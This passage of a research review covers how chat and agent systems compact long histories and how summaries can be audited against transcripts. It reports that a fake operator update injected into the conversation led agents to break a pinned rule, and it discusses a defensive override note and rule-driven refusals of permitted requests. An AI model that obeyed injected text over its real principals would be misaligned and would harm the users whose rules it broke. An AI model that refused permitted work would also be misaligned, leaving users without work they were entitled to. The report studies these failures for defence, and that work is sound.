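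### A separate list of instructions

A system can also record the user's instructions separately instead of relying on the compactor to preserve them. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived, along with the assistant's previous message and a list of the instructions found so far. The prompt told the model to add an instruction to the list only if it would clearly still apply when the user asked an unrelated question several turns later. The model wrote each instruction as one sentence, with a short quote as evidence. At each compaction, the software appended the list to the summary.

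The list retained 90.3% of the planted instructions in chat, 93.7% in tool use and 95.1% in research. Compliance was between 93.4% and 96.3%, within about two percentage points of the rate with a fresh reminder. The list took little processing time, at most 13 seconds for a chat of 100,000 tokens.

These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on real requests. The planted instructions begin with "For the rest of this session", which nearly answers the question in the model's prompt. The extractor results also cover only planted instructions, not the natural ones from GitHub. The retention score measures whether the planted instruction is on the list, but not how many one-off requests the model wrongly adds from the other 250 or so messages in a chat.

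The method is also weakest on instructions about actions, such as "draft them and let me send them myself". In chat, it kept only 82.7% of these, compared with 95.3% of instructions about the format of replies. Missing an instruction about actions could do the most damage, because these rules stop an assistant from acting without permission.

Chen tested constraint pinning, a method that applies once the system has identified a rule. The software stores the rule outside the part of the history that it compacts, reinserts it word for word after every compaction, and checks that the new context still implies it. In the main tests, violations fell from 30% to 0% across all seven models, and pinning added about 47 tokens. The drop to zero is unsurprising, since none of these models had broken a rule that was visible in the full history.

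A prominent rule could make an agent refuse things it is allowed to do. Chen tested this by giving three models seven permitted requests, such as sending an email inside the company. The agents completed 99% of them when the rule was pinned and 90% when it was in its original place in the full history.

Each of these test sessions had one clear rule, stated in its own turn. In an ordinary chat, finding the rules is the harder step. The extractor attempts this, but pinning requires the rules to have been identified already.

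### When the rules change

Neither method handles a revised rule well. The extractor compares a new instruction with its list only to avoid duplicates, and Wang and colleagues don't describe a step for editing or removing an entry. If the Lisbon user raises the limit to 2,000 euros, both limits could stay on the list. Or the model might treat the new limit as a duplicate and keep only the old one.

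Withdrawing a rule causes a similar problem. "You can book without asking now" could be added to the list below the rule it cancels, and the assistant would have to infer that the later entry overrides the earlier one.

A false message can override a pinned rule. When Chen inserted a fake update from the operator who had set the rule into the recent conversation, the agents broke the rule in 17% of sessions. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rule lowered this to 10%. Chen concludes that genuine changes need a separate channel that text in the conversation cannot imitate. In a personal chat, though, the user normally changes the rules by typing in the conversation, so the same note could block a real change. Since the software knows which messages came from the user, it could accept changes only from those.

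Neither method covers most implicit instructions. Chen limits pinning to rules that the software can quote, and the extractor discards uncertain cases. For example, a user who mentions a bad knee has given no explicit instruction. The extractor's prompt excludes background facts unless they imply a constraint on the assistant's behaviour, so a small model would keep this one only if it inferred that a bad knee rules out a third-floor flat.

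Conflicting instructions are untested. Two of the 15 instructions that Wang and colleagues planted contradict each other. One tells the assistant to make changes without asking for confirmation, and the other tells it to wait for the user's go-ahead. Each test used only one instruction, so the two never appeared together.

Space is a smaller concern. At 47 tokens each, 100 rules would take up 4,700 tokens. Chen also pinned the relevant rule among 15 unrelated ones and found no violations in 60 sessions, though the true rate could be as high as about 6%. However, this test contained no outdated rules, and a list that only grows will fill with them in a chat that lasts for months.

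### Deleting entries without a source

A list of instructions protects against omissions but not inventions. To remove inventions, Min and Chen turned the source check described earlier into a repair called Source-Judged Compaction. The compactor writes its summary as usual, the judge model Jev scores each entry, and the software deletes the unsupported entries without changing the rest. The agent continues from the shortened summary, which is also the starting point for the next one. The software repeats the check at every compaction.

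Min and Chen tested this in AppWorld and in OfficeBench, a set of office tasks with documents, spreadsheets and email. The table gives the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts.

| Test and model | Full history | Ordinary summaries | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
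| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

The gains over ordinary summaries range from 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. OfficeBench has only 95 tasks, so the smallest gain is two tasks, and the average success rate in that setting fell by one point. The AppWorld gains of 15 and 12 tasks out of 168 are more convincing.

The reason the method works is less clear. Entries with a source were correct hardly more often than entries without one, so deletion doesn't simply remove errors. A likely explanation is that when the software deletes the compactor's version of the user's request, the agent has to reread the original, which is always available in these tests. In the habit log case, the software deleted the entry about leaving out meditation, and the agent then correctly changed the answer to "no" in all three runs. But Min and Chen examined ten AppWorld tasks that the agent solved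 every time with the repair and failed at least twice without it, and they could trace the earlier failure to an unsupported entry in only four.

The method also deletes useful entries. In one task, the software removed the compactor's correct note that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the restriction from the user's request, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed two of its three runs.

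The choice of judge also matters. When the compactor judged its own entries, the AppWorld result for GPT-5.6 Luna was slightly better than with Jev (75.6%). In the other three settings, the result was 4 to 8 points worse than with no deletion.

Deletion would be riskier in an ordinary chat, where the model usually can't reread the user's earlier messages after a compaction. If the judge didn't also treat those messages as a source, the method could delete the instruction "book nothing without approval" from the Lisbon summary along with the invented hotel approval. Min and Chen say the judge would need to use those messages, but they have not tested this.

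### Keeping the original words

Some systems avoid distortion by not rewriting the history. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) tested the method described earlier of removing old tool results, which it calls observation masking. The coding agent kept only the tool results from its last ten turns. Tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn, so masking removed most of the history without changing the agent's reasoning or actions.

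They compared masking with LLM summaries on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% |

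Each figure has a margin of error of about three to four points, so masking and summaries did about equally well in the first four rows. Both roughly halved the agent's cost in most settings, and masking was cheaper in four of the five. These models are now old, but Salle and colleagues tested newer ones and also found that no method clearly beat default summarising on task scores.

Masking only slows the growth of the history, so a long session eventually needs another method, and a chat without tools needs one from the start.

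*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) extends deletion from tool results to whole stretches of work. As the agent works, it labels each stretch as exploration, such as reading files, or action, such as editing them. When it begins an action, it names the explorations that the action relies on. Once the context exceeds a limit, a program deletes material in a fixed order. It starts with the oldest finished action, because that action's effects are already saved in the files, and removes an exploration only after every action that relied on it has been deleted. Within each stretch, it removes the bulkiest and most easily recovered material, such as search results, early. It never deletes user messages.

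In the main test, an agent based on GPT-5.4 worked through all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, in a single session of about 80 million tokens with a limit of 80,000. It solved 68.25% of them, compared with 68.40% when each task had its own session. This is good evidence that material left over from earlier tasks did not confuse the agent, but weak evidence that the method preserves what matters, because the tasks are independent and an agent that forgot every earlier task could have done just as well.

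In a small case study, Semenov and Dorofeev ran sequences of related tasks on three software projects, once with their method and once with ordinary compaction. Both agents completed the two easier sequences. On the Linux kernel, the agent with ordinary compaction had to rediscover details from the first task before it could finish the second. The agent using their method still had those details, but it later got stuck in a loop and needed help from a person.

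The method depends on the agent's labels. If the agent marks an exploration as an action or forgets to name a dependency, the program may delete something that is still needed. With a tight limit of about 50,000 tokens, accuracy held up, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent reread files it had already examined. The method also still uses some summaries, since the agent writes a short description of each exploration, and only this description remains after the program deletes the rest.

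The rule about user messages is the part most relevant to chat. It would keep "book nothing without approval" in the user's own words for as long as the user's messages fit in the window. But it doesn't cover the assistant's messages, so it could keep a user's "Yes, please" without the question it answered, and it would not protect the assistant's promise to flag non-refundable fares.

### Training the compactor

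The repairs so far work with existing models, but developers can also train a model to write better summaries through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The result depends on how the attempts are scored. According to *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026), earlier work that trained an agent and its summaries together typically rewarded only success at the final task. Final success is a weak signal of a summary's quality, because a long run may include several compactions and many later decisions that also affect the outcome.

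Training can still improve fidelity. In the grading of coding summaries described earlier, the agent trained with compaction in *CompactionRL* scored 4.00 out of 5 for preserving the task's requirements and constraints, compared with 3.67 for the agent trained without it. The share of scores of 2 or below fell from 22.2% to 11.9%.

*AutoCompact* (2026) gives an example of what a compactor can learn from being rewarded for success. One version, trained to imitate sample summaries, recorded an unresolved syntax error but recommended finishing without further action, and the run failed because of that error. A second version, rewarded only when the agent's later actions succeeded, recommended checking the work first, and its run passed. This is a single pair of runs, but it shows that a summary can contain the right fact and still give the wrong advice. However, if the training tasks contain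 no standing instructions, the compactor earns no reward for keeping them.

Jiang and colleagues add a reward for preserving the agent's behaviour, which is close to sufficiency as defined earlier. After a compaction, they let the agent continue from the summary and compare the probabilities it gives to each next token with those it would have given with the full history:

D = Σ KL(π(· | summary, s) ‖ π(· | history, s))

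Here π is the model's distribution over the next token, s is everything since the compaction, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are, with 0 meaning identical. The sum runs over the tokens the agent writes. A summary gets a higher reward when D is small, and training also pushes the agent to act as it would have with the full history. Compared with rewarding success alone, this raised the scores of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, by 4.6 points on a set of web research tasks and by 4.3 points on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the gain may come from the agent's training rather than from better summaries.

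The comparison stops at the next compaction. If the Lisbon user talks only about museums until then, a summary without the approval rule will probably produce much the same replies as the full history, so the compactor receives almost no penalty for dropping the rule.

In *SUMONE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a summarising model by directly rewarding the content of its summaries. They split a history into blocks of about 512 tokens, hide half of them, and have a second model reconstruct the hidden blocks from the summary and the remaining text. A judge scores how much of each hidden block the second model recovers and how much of its reconstruction is correct, and a penalty discourages long summaries. This training does not require running the agent's tasks.

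The trained compactor has only 2 billion parameters. A coding agent using its summaries solved 59% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56% when the agent summarised its own history and 63% when it had the full history. Using the compactor's summaries cost about a quarter as much as using the full history.

Results were less encouraging on LongMemEval-S, the test closest to ordinary chat, which has questions about long histories of chats with an assistant. The score was 0.47 with the trained compactor, 0.43 with the same model before training, and 0.77 with the full history. Training helped with facts that had changed over time (0.43, up from 0.24) but hurt on questions that required combining several conversations (0.41, down from 0.51). Zhang and colleagues had trained the compactor only on web searches and coding sessions. Their reward also gives every hidden block equal weight, so a block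 containing the user's only rule about bookings counts no more than a block of search results.

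## Can a summary be checked against the original transcript?

Even a well-trained compactor makes mistakes, and Semenov and Dorofeev write that these are "not detectable from the compacted context alone". Finding them requires comparing the summary with the transcript. This is possible for any conversation whose messages still exist, but most products lack something needed for a proper comparison, or audit.

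### What an audit needs

An auditor needs the exact transcript to check a summary. Without it, they can judge only whether the summary is plausible. Developers can easily lose the transcript, because OpenAI tells them they may drop everything before the latest encrypted item to keep requests small. This is sensible for speed, but it leaves an auditor with nothing to check the summary against unless the developer has saved a copy. An altered transcript is worse than a missing one, because a summary that matches the alterations would pass the check.

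The auditor also has to be able to read the summary. If they can't, they can only question the model that uses it. One of OpenAI's code samples illustrates this. It compacts a chat about a trip to Kyoto and then asks the model, "Which city is my trip to?" A correct answer shows that the city survived, but not whether rules the tester didn't ask about survived too. The answer might also come from a user message that the service kept word for word rather than from the encrypted item.

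When a chat has been compacted several times, an auditor can find which compaction dropped a detail if the system stored every summary together with the stretch of conversation it replaced. Suppose the third summary of the Lisbon chat lacks the rule about approval. If the system stored only that summary, the auditor can't tell whether the third compactor overlooked the rule or never received it.

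If each entry links to its source turns, the auditor does not have to search for them, which can turn up the wrong passage. For the outdated limit of 1,800 euros, a link to the message in which the user set it would also show how old the figure is, giving the auditor a reason to look for a later change.

Finally, a person or model other than the compactor should check the summary. A model that took the user's silence about the hotel for approval may well do so again when it checks its own work. In Min and Chen's tests, described earlier, letting the compactor judge its own entries gave worse results than deleting nothing in three of four settings. Software can easily separate the two roles. According to UK AISI, Inspect already lets developers choose a different model to write the summary.

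### What users and developers can see

Anthropic's help page describes no way for users of the Claude apps to open the summary. Some smaller chat products let users see theirs. Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction* describes the college's own chat service, which greys out the messages that a summary has replaced and puts a divider below them. Users can click the divider to open the summary, then edit and save it. TypingMind, another chat app, can insert a "Context summarized" checkpoint that expands to show the full text.

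A user who opened the Lisbon summary this way could correct "Going to Lisbon" in seconds. The correction should last, because Dartmouth's second summary builds on the first. But a mistake in the user's edit would last too, and the page doesn't mention any record of the earlier wording.

Under the Agent Client Protocol proposal mentioned earlier, each compaction would get an identifier, a fixed place in the conversation and a status: in progress, completed, failed or cancelled. The readable summary is optional, and an agent should leave it out if the only version is encrypted or if it could reveal context that the user couldn't otherwise see. When included, the summary omits hidden instructions and may not contain everything the model reads. The draft also has no field linking an entry to its source. The user would know that a compaction had happened and where, but could only partly audit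 it.

Developers usually see more, but how much depends on whose compactor they use. Earendil's Pi writes its summaries in plain text, while UK AISI describes the output of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's services as a "provider-specific representation". Anthropic says its version is a summary that Claude writes on the server, and suggests that developers write their own prompt if the default one drops something they need. But OpenAI's output is encrypted, so developers can't tell from it what was dropped.

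*Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes earlier documentation saying that the service kept all user messages verbatim and encrypted the rest. Vercel's *OpenAI Responses Compaction with AI Gateway* describes the output in the same way. OpenAI's current guide says only that the new context can include items from the old one. If the user's messages are kept verbatim, a developer can search them for "book nothing without approval", but the assistant's promise to flag non-refundable fares would be in the encrypted part.

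### Local transcript files

Claude Code comes closest to meeting the requirements. According to Anthropic, it continuously saves sessions to transcript files on the user's computer. The format is described in a blog post by Claude (2026), which the model wrote for a user after they had worked through his files together. At each compaction, the program adds a boundary record with the number of tokens in use and the identifier of the last message before the compaction. The summary follows, labelled as generated. The original messages are above the boundary in the same file.

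An auditor therefore has the transcript, a readable summary and the point where the summary replaced the transcript, but no links from individual summary entries to turns. They may also have to reassemble the conversation, because 62 of the user's 825 files continued an earlier session and repeated some of its records. The post covers one person's files and dates from February 2026, so the format may have changed since.

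Claude Code also deletes these files after 30 days by default. Willison (2025) complained about this and published a setting that postpones deletion by 274 years. The default was still 30 days in 2026, according to tsukuboshi's *I investigated the storage location and retention period (cleanupPeriodDays) of Claude Code*. Users who discover an error in a summary two months later may have no transcript to check it against.

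### A chat of over six thousand messages

The text a user can read may differ completely from the text the model can read. In *Why did Claude suddenly forget what had happened in a long chat?*, EshAlora (2026) describes such a case. It is one user's first-hand account, and parts of it rely on the models' statements to the user.

EshAlora had been playing a dark thriller with Claude models in a single chat since 5 August 2026. By October the chat had over six thousand messages and had gone through at least six compactions. After the 29 September compaction, Claude Opus 5.5 continued the scene but was missing events from a few scenes earlier, and it guessed one of them wrong. When EshAlora asked what it could still see, it said it had only a brief summary and its own note files.

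The model then tried to recover the older text in two ways, starting with a transcript file. EshAlora's data export shows that after each of four earlier compactions, the app had told the model that such a file held the full conversation. The model needed the file because none of those compactions had left it any recent messages. On 29 September, however, the file began at the compaction, so the older text wasn't in it.

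The model also had a tool for reading past chats, but it reported that the tool returned the error "Content redacted, chat flagged by safety classifier". Claude Fable 5, in another chat in the same project, reported the same message when it tried to read the thriller. The tool opened a different chat in that project, one that EshAlora considers equally dark. EshAlora eventually retold the important events, and the model wrote them down.

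The cause is uncertain. Safety filters had stopped six replies in the chat between 21 and 24 September, and a search of the chat returned nothing later than about 15 minutes before the first stop. EshAlora suspects that this first stop, which came after a harmless question about why the model kept adding blocks of reasoning to the game, led to the flag. But Anthropic also merged ordinary chat with Cowork in the app in late September, which could explain the shortened file. A second chat, which had no flag, kept its full transcript through a compaction, but EshAlora notes that one such chat isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

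The evidence for the missing file is fairly good, since the export includes a listing of it. The evidence for the error message is weaker because EshAlora never saw the tool's raw output. However, two models reported the message in identical words, which makes it less likely that it was invented.

EshAlora's account doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement that it keeps the full chat history. The user could still download data about the chat, but the model couldn't access the old scenes it needed to continue. According to EshAlora, the app gave no warning that it had flagged the chat as a whole.

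### Commitments as records

Comparing two pieces of prose takes judgement, so some researchers propose storing commitments in a form that a program can compare. Trukhina and Vashkelis set out such a scheme, Context Codec, in May 2026. It turns each commitment into a record with nine fields:

a = (type, subject, predicate, value, modality, scope, evidence, confidence, risk)

The modality separates "must" from "should" or "prefers". The evidence field points to the message the record came from, and the last two fields give the extractor's confidence and the harm that losing the record could do. Four of the fields identify what the record is about:

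id(a) = norm(type, subject, predicate, scope)

Here norm converts different wordings to a standard form, so "don't use libs" and "no external libraries" become the same record. Two records with the same id match if their values are equivalent and conflict if their values are incompatible.

In the Lisbon chat, the transcript would yield a record for the trip's maximum budget with the value 2,000 euros, and the summary one with the same id and the value 1,800. A program can flag that conflict without a language model. It can also report that the summary has no record with the approval rule's id. Producing the records is harder, because if the software fails to recognise "wait for my go-ahead" and "needs approval" as the same rule, it will report an omission that isn't there.

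Trukhina and Vashkelis tried the scheme on five short cases, one of which is a different trip to Lisbon. They listed the 12 to 15 critical commitments in each case, wrote the compressed versions and scored them themselves. These are the results for the trip, with tokens counted by a simple rule that splits the text into words and punctuation:

| Version | Tokens | Commitments kept |
|---|---|---|
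| Original chat | 99 | |
| Ordinary prose summary | 31 | 67% |
| Structured prose | 74 | 100% |
| Their compact notation | 76 | 100% |
| Records in JSON, a standard data format | 138 | 100% |

The perfect scores mean little because the same people decided what mattered and then wrote it down, as Trukhina and Vashkelis acknowledge. They propose a fairer test but haven't run it. A separate model would reconstruct the records from the compressed version alone, and these would be compared with the original list. Structured prose did as well as the special notation, which suggests that the benefit comes from listing the commitments, not from the format. The JSON version is longer than the chat it replaces, though this would matter less in a chat of 100,000 tokens with only a few dozen commitments.

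The scheme depends on the extractor, the model or program that finds commitments in the text. Trukhina and Vashkelis propose keeping the original message whenever the extractor has low confidence in an important record. This helps with doubtful records but not with commitments the extractor missed. If the same extractor processes both the transcript and the summary, any rule it can't detect will be missing from both lists, and the comparison will show a perfect match.

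### What a hash proves

Another approach is to store each fact with its source and a hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 256 bits. Changing a single character produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Someone who saved the hash of a transcript can check later whether the transcript has changed.

The Knowledge Objects in *Facts as First Class Objects* have both a hash and a source, but the hash serves a different purpose:

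key = SHA-256(subject ‖ predicate)

The sign ‖ means that one text follows the other. The key is an address for finding the record and doesn't depend on the value, so it can't reveal tampering. If someone changed the Lisbon budget from 2,000 to 20,000 euros, the key would stay the same. This helps an audit in one way, because the old and new limits would share an address and be easy to find together. The source field can also be vague. In the paper's example, the source for a decision against the database Redis is "team meeting, 2025-01-15", which identifies the meeting but not the words an auditor would need to read.

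To reveal changes, a hash has to cover the full text. Bernstein's *Proactive context compaction* describes a tool for coordinating AI agents that does this. At each compaction it stores a receipt with the hash of the text before and the hash of the text after, and it links the receipts in a chain. In a typical chain of this kind, each receipt r has a code that also depends on the previous one:

hᵢ = HMAC(k, rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

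HMAC is a hash that requires a secret key. Anyone who alters an old receipt without the key breaks the chain from that point on, and Bernstein has a command that checks for this. Bernstein compacts agents' task descriptions, not chats, but the same method would work for a chat.

Hashes have limits even when they cover everything. Whoever holds the key can alter a receipt and recompute the rest of the chain, so the audited party should not hold the key. A valid hash also shows only that the text has not changed since the system first hashed it. If the app had already lost part of the conversation, the hash would match the incomplete version.

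Most importantly, a hash can't show that an entry interprets the conversation fairly. Suppose the Lisbon summary links "User approved the hotel" to the two messages in which the assistant suggested the hotel and the user changed the subject. If the system hashes the entry and both messages, every later check will succeed even though the entry is false. Bernstein also has rules that reject a summary if code blocks or error messages are missing from it. A program can verify this exactly, but no such rule can determine whether the user's silence about the hotel meant approval.

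### An audit of the Lisbon summary

In this example, the Lisbon transcript is intact and its turns are numbered. The user says in turn 2 that they are leaning towards Lisbon, sets a limit of 1,800 euros in turn 4, and says in turn 6 to book nothing without their approval. In turn 7 the assistant promises to flag non-refundable fares. The user gives the dates in turn 10 and mentions being vegetarian in turn 14. The assistant suggests a hotel in turn 21, but the user asks about museums instead in turn 22. In turn 30 the user raises the limit to 2,000 euros.

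In the forward pass, the auditor starts from the summary and looks for the source of each entry. "Going to Lisbon" comes from turn 2, where the user was still undecided, so the auditor marks a distortion. "3 to 7 May" matches turn 10 and is correct. "User approved the hotel" points to turns 21 and 22, which contain no approval. "Limit 1,800" matches turn 4 but is wrong, and the auditor will catch the error only by reading on to turn 30.

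The forward pass ends here because the summary has only four entries. None of them leads to turns 6, 7 or 14, so the auditor has had no reason to open those turns, and a more careful judge wouldn't change that.

In the backward pass, the auditor checks whether each turn of the transcript contains something that still matters and, if so, whether the summary keeps it. The auditor finds that the summary omits the approval rule from turn 6 and the vegetarian diet from turn 14, and gives a different limit from the one in turn 30. Turn 22 is a finished question about museums, so nothing from it needs to be in the summary.

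| Error | Forward pass | Backward pass, user turns only | Backward pass, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon recorded as decided | Found | Found | Found |
| Outdated limit | Found only by reading later turns | Found | Found |
| Missing approval rule | Missed | Found | Found |
| Missing vegetarian diet | Missed | Found | Found |
| Missing promise about fares | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Invented hotel approval | Found | Missed | Possibly found |

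The promise is in one of the assistant's messages, so an audit limited to user turns misses it. The invented approval is a summary entry that no turn supports, so a backward pass may miss it. An auditor who reads every turn might notice the unanswered suggestion in turn 21 and check how the summary treats it, but only the forward pass is sure to reach the entry.

### What the audit would cost

The backward pass uses the most tokens because it has to cover the whole transcript. Suppose a chat has 250 exchanges of 400 tokens each, or 100,000 tokens in total, and the judge also needs a 1,000-token summary and 300 tokens of instructions. The judge could read everything in one request of about 101,000 tokens, but it would then have to find a few rules in a very long text, which is the same task that compactors fail at.

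The most careful version sends each exchange separately, together with the summary:

250 × (400 + 1,000 + 300) = 425,000 tokens

A compromise is to send 25 blocks of 4,000 tokens:

25 × (4,000 + 1,000 + 300) = 132,500 tokens

*Facts as First Class Objects* reports costs that imply a price of about 3 dollars per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that price, the single request costs about 30 cents, the blocks 40 cents and the separate exchanges 1.28 dollars, plus a little for the judge's written verdicts. Caching would make the separate exchanges cheaper, because most of their tokens are the same summary and instructions repeated 250 times. A forward pass is cheaper if the entries have links. With 40 entries and 1,000 tokens of source text for each, it takes about 54,000 tokens, or 16 cents.

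These sums are small for a company that audits a sample of chats, but large for one that audits every compaction for millions of users. The block version reads about a third more text than the compactor did. A system could make later audits cost less by keeping the list of live items from the first audit and reading only that list and the new turns, but every later audit would then also miss any item left off the list.

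A person would need about five hours to read 100,000 tokens, but users can check a summary faster because they remember some of what they asked for. Someone who reads a one-page summary and notices that it doesn't mention their diet has partly checked it for omissions in two minutes. This is a strong practical reason to make summaries readable, even in products that will never run a full audit.

### Where an audit falls short

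An LLM judge would do most of this checking, and even a good one makes too many mistakes for a long transcript. In one of the narrow checks described earlier, the judge and the human annotators disagreed on 9 facts out of 100. Suppose the summary has lost three requirements from the 250 exchanges, and the judge catches all three but wrongly flags 4% of the other exchanges. That adds about ten false alarms. A person could review all 13 flagged items in a few minutes, but a system that automatically added them to the summary would include requests that no longer apply.

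Implicit meaning is hard for any auditor to check. If the Lisbon user mentions that their sister is coming too, the assistant now needs to look for two seats, even though the user gave no instruction. A judge that reads only that exchange may mistake the remark for small talk. Trukhina and Vashkelis consider their own scheme less suitable as a full replacement for the original text in emotional, legal, medical or literary conversations. In these conversations, the user may be the only person who can say what a remark was meant to change.

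An audit also conflicts with privacy because it requires someone to keep the full transcript, which may contain health details or passwords, and often sends that transcript to a second model. Bernstein scans text for credentials before sending anything to be summarised. It replaces those it can isolate with a placeholder, and cancels the whole compaction if it can't determine where the sensitive part ends. Its log records the secret only as a hash. A plain hash protects the short facts in chats less well. A nine-digit phone number has only a billion possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them within minutes. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

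European data protection law gives people the right, in many situations, to have a company erase their personal data. But if a user deletes the message about being vegetarian, the summary may still contain the fact, and so may every later summary based on it. Source links would help by identifying which entries must also be deleted. Once the message is gone, though, nobody can verify an entry that remains. Claude Code's 30-day default is one compromise between protecting privacy and keeping summaries verifiable, and it favours privacy.

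An intact transcript doesn't help a model that doesn't open it. When Salle and colleagues gave agents a saved copy of the full history, their scores did not improve. In EshAlora's chat, the model guessed first and tried to look up the older text only after the user had questioned it. A model whose summary lacks the approval rule has even less reason to look, because it has no sign that the rule existed. The software could search for the model instead. Before any payment, for instance, it could retrieve every earlier user message about booking or spending and give the model the originals. This would protect the Lisbon user from an unwanted ticket even if the summary were faulty, provided that the search also recognises a rule in other words, such as "don't buy anything until I say so".
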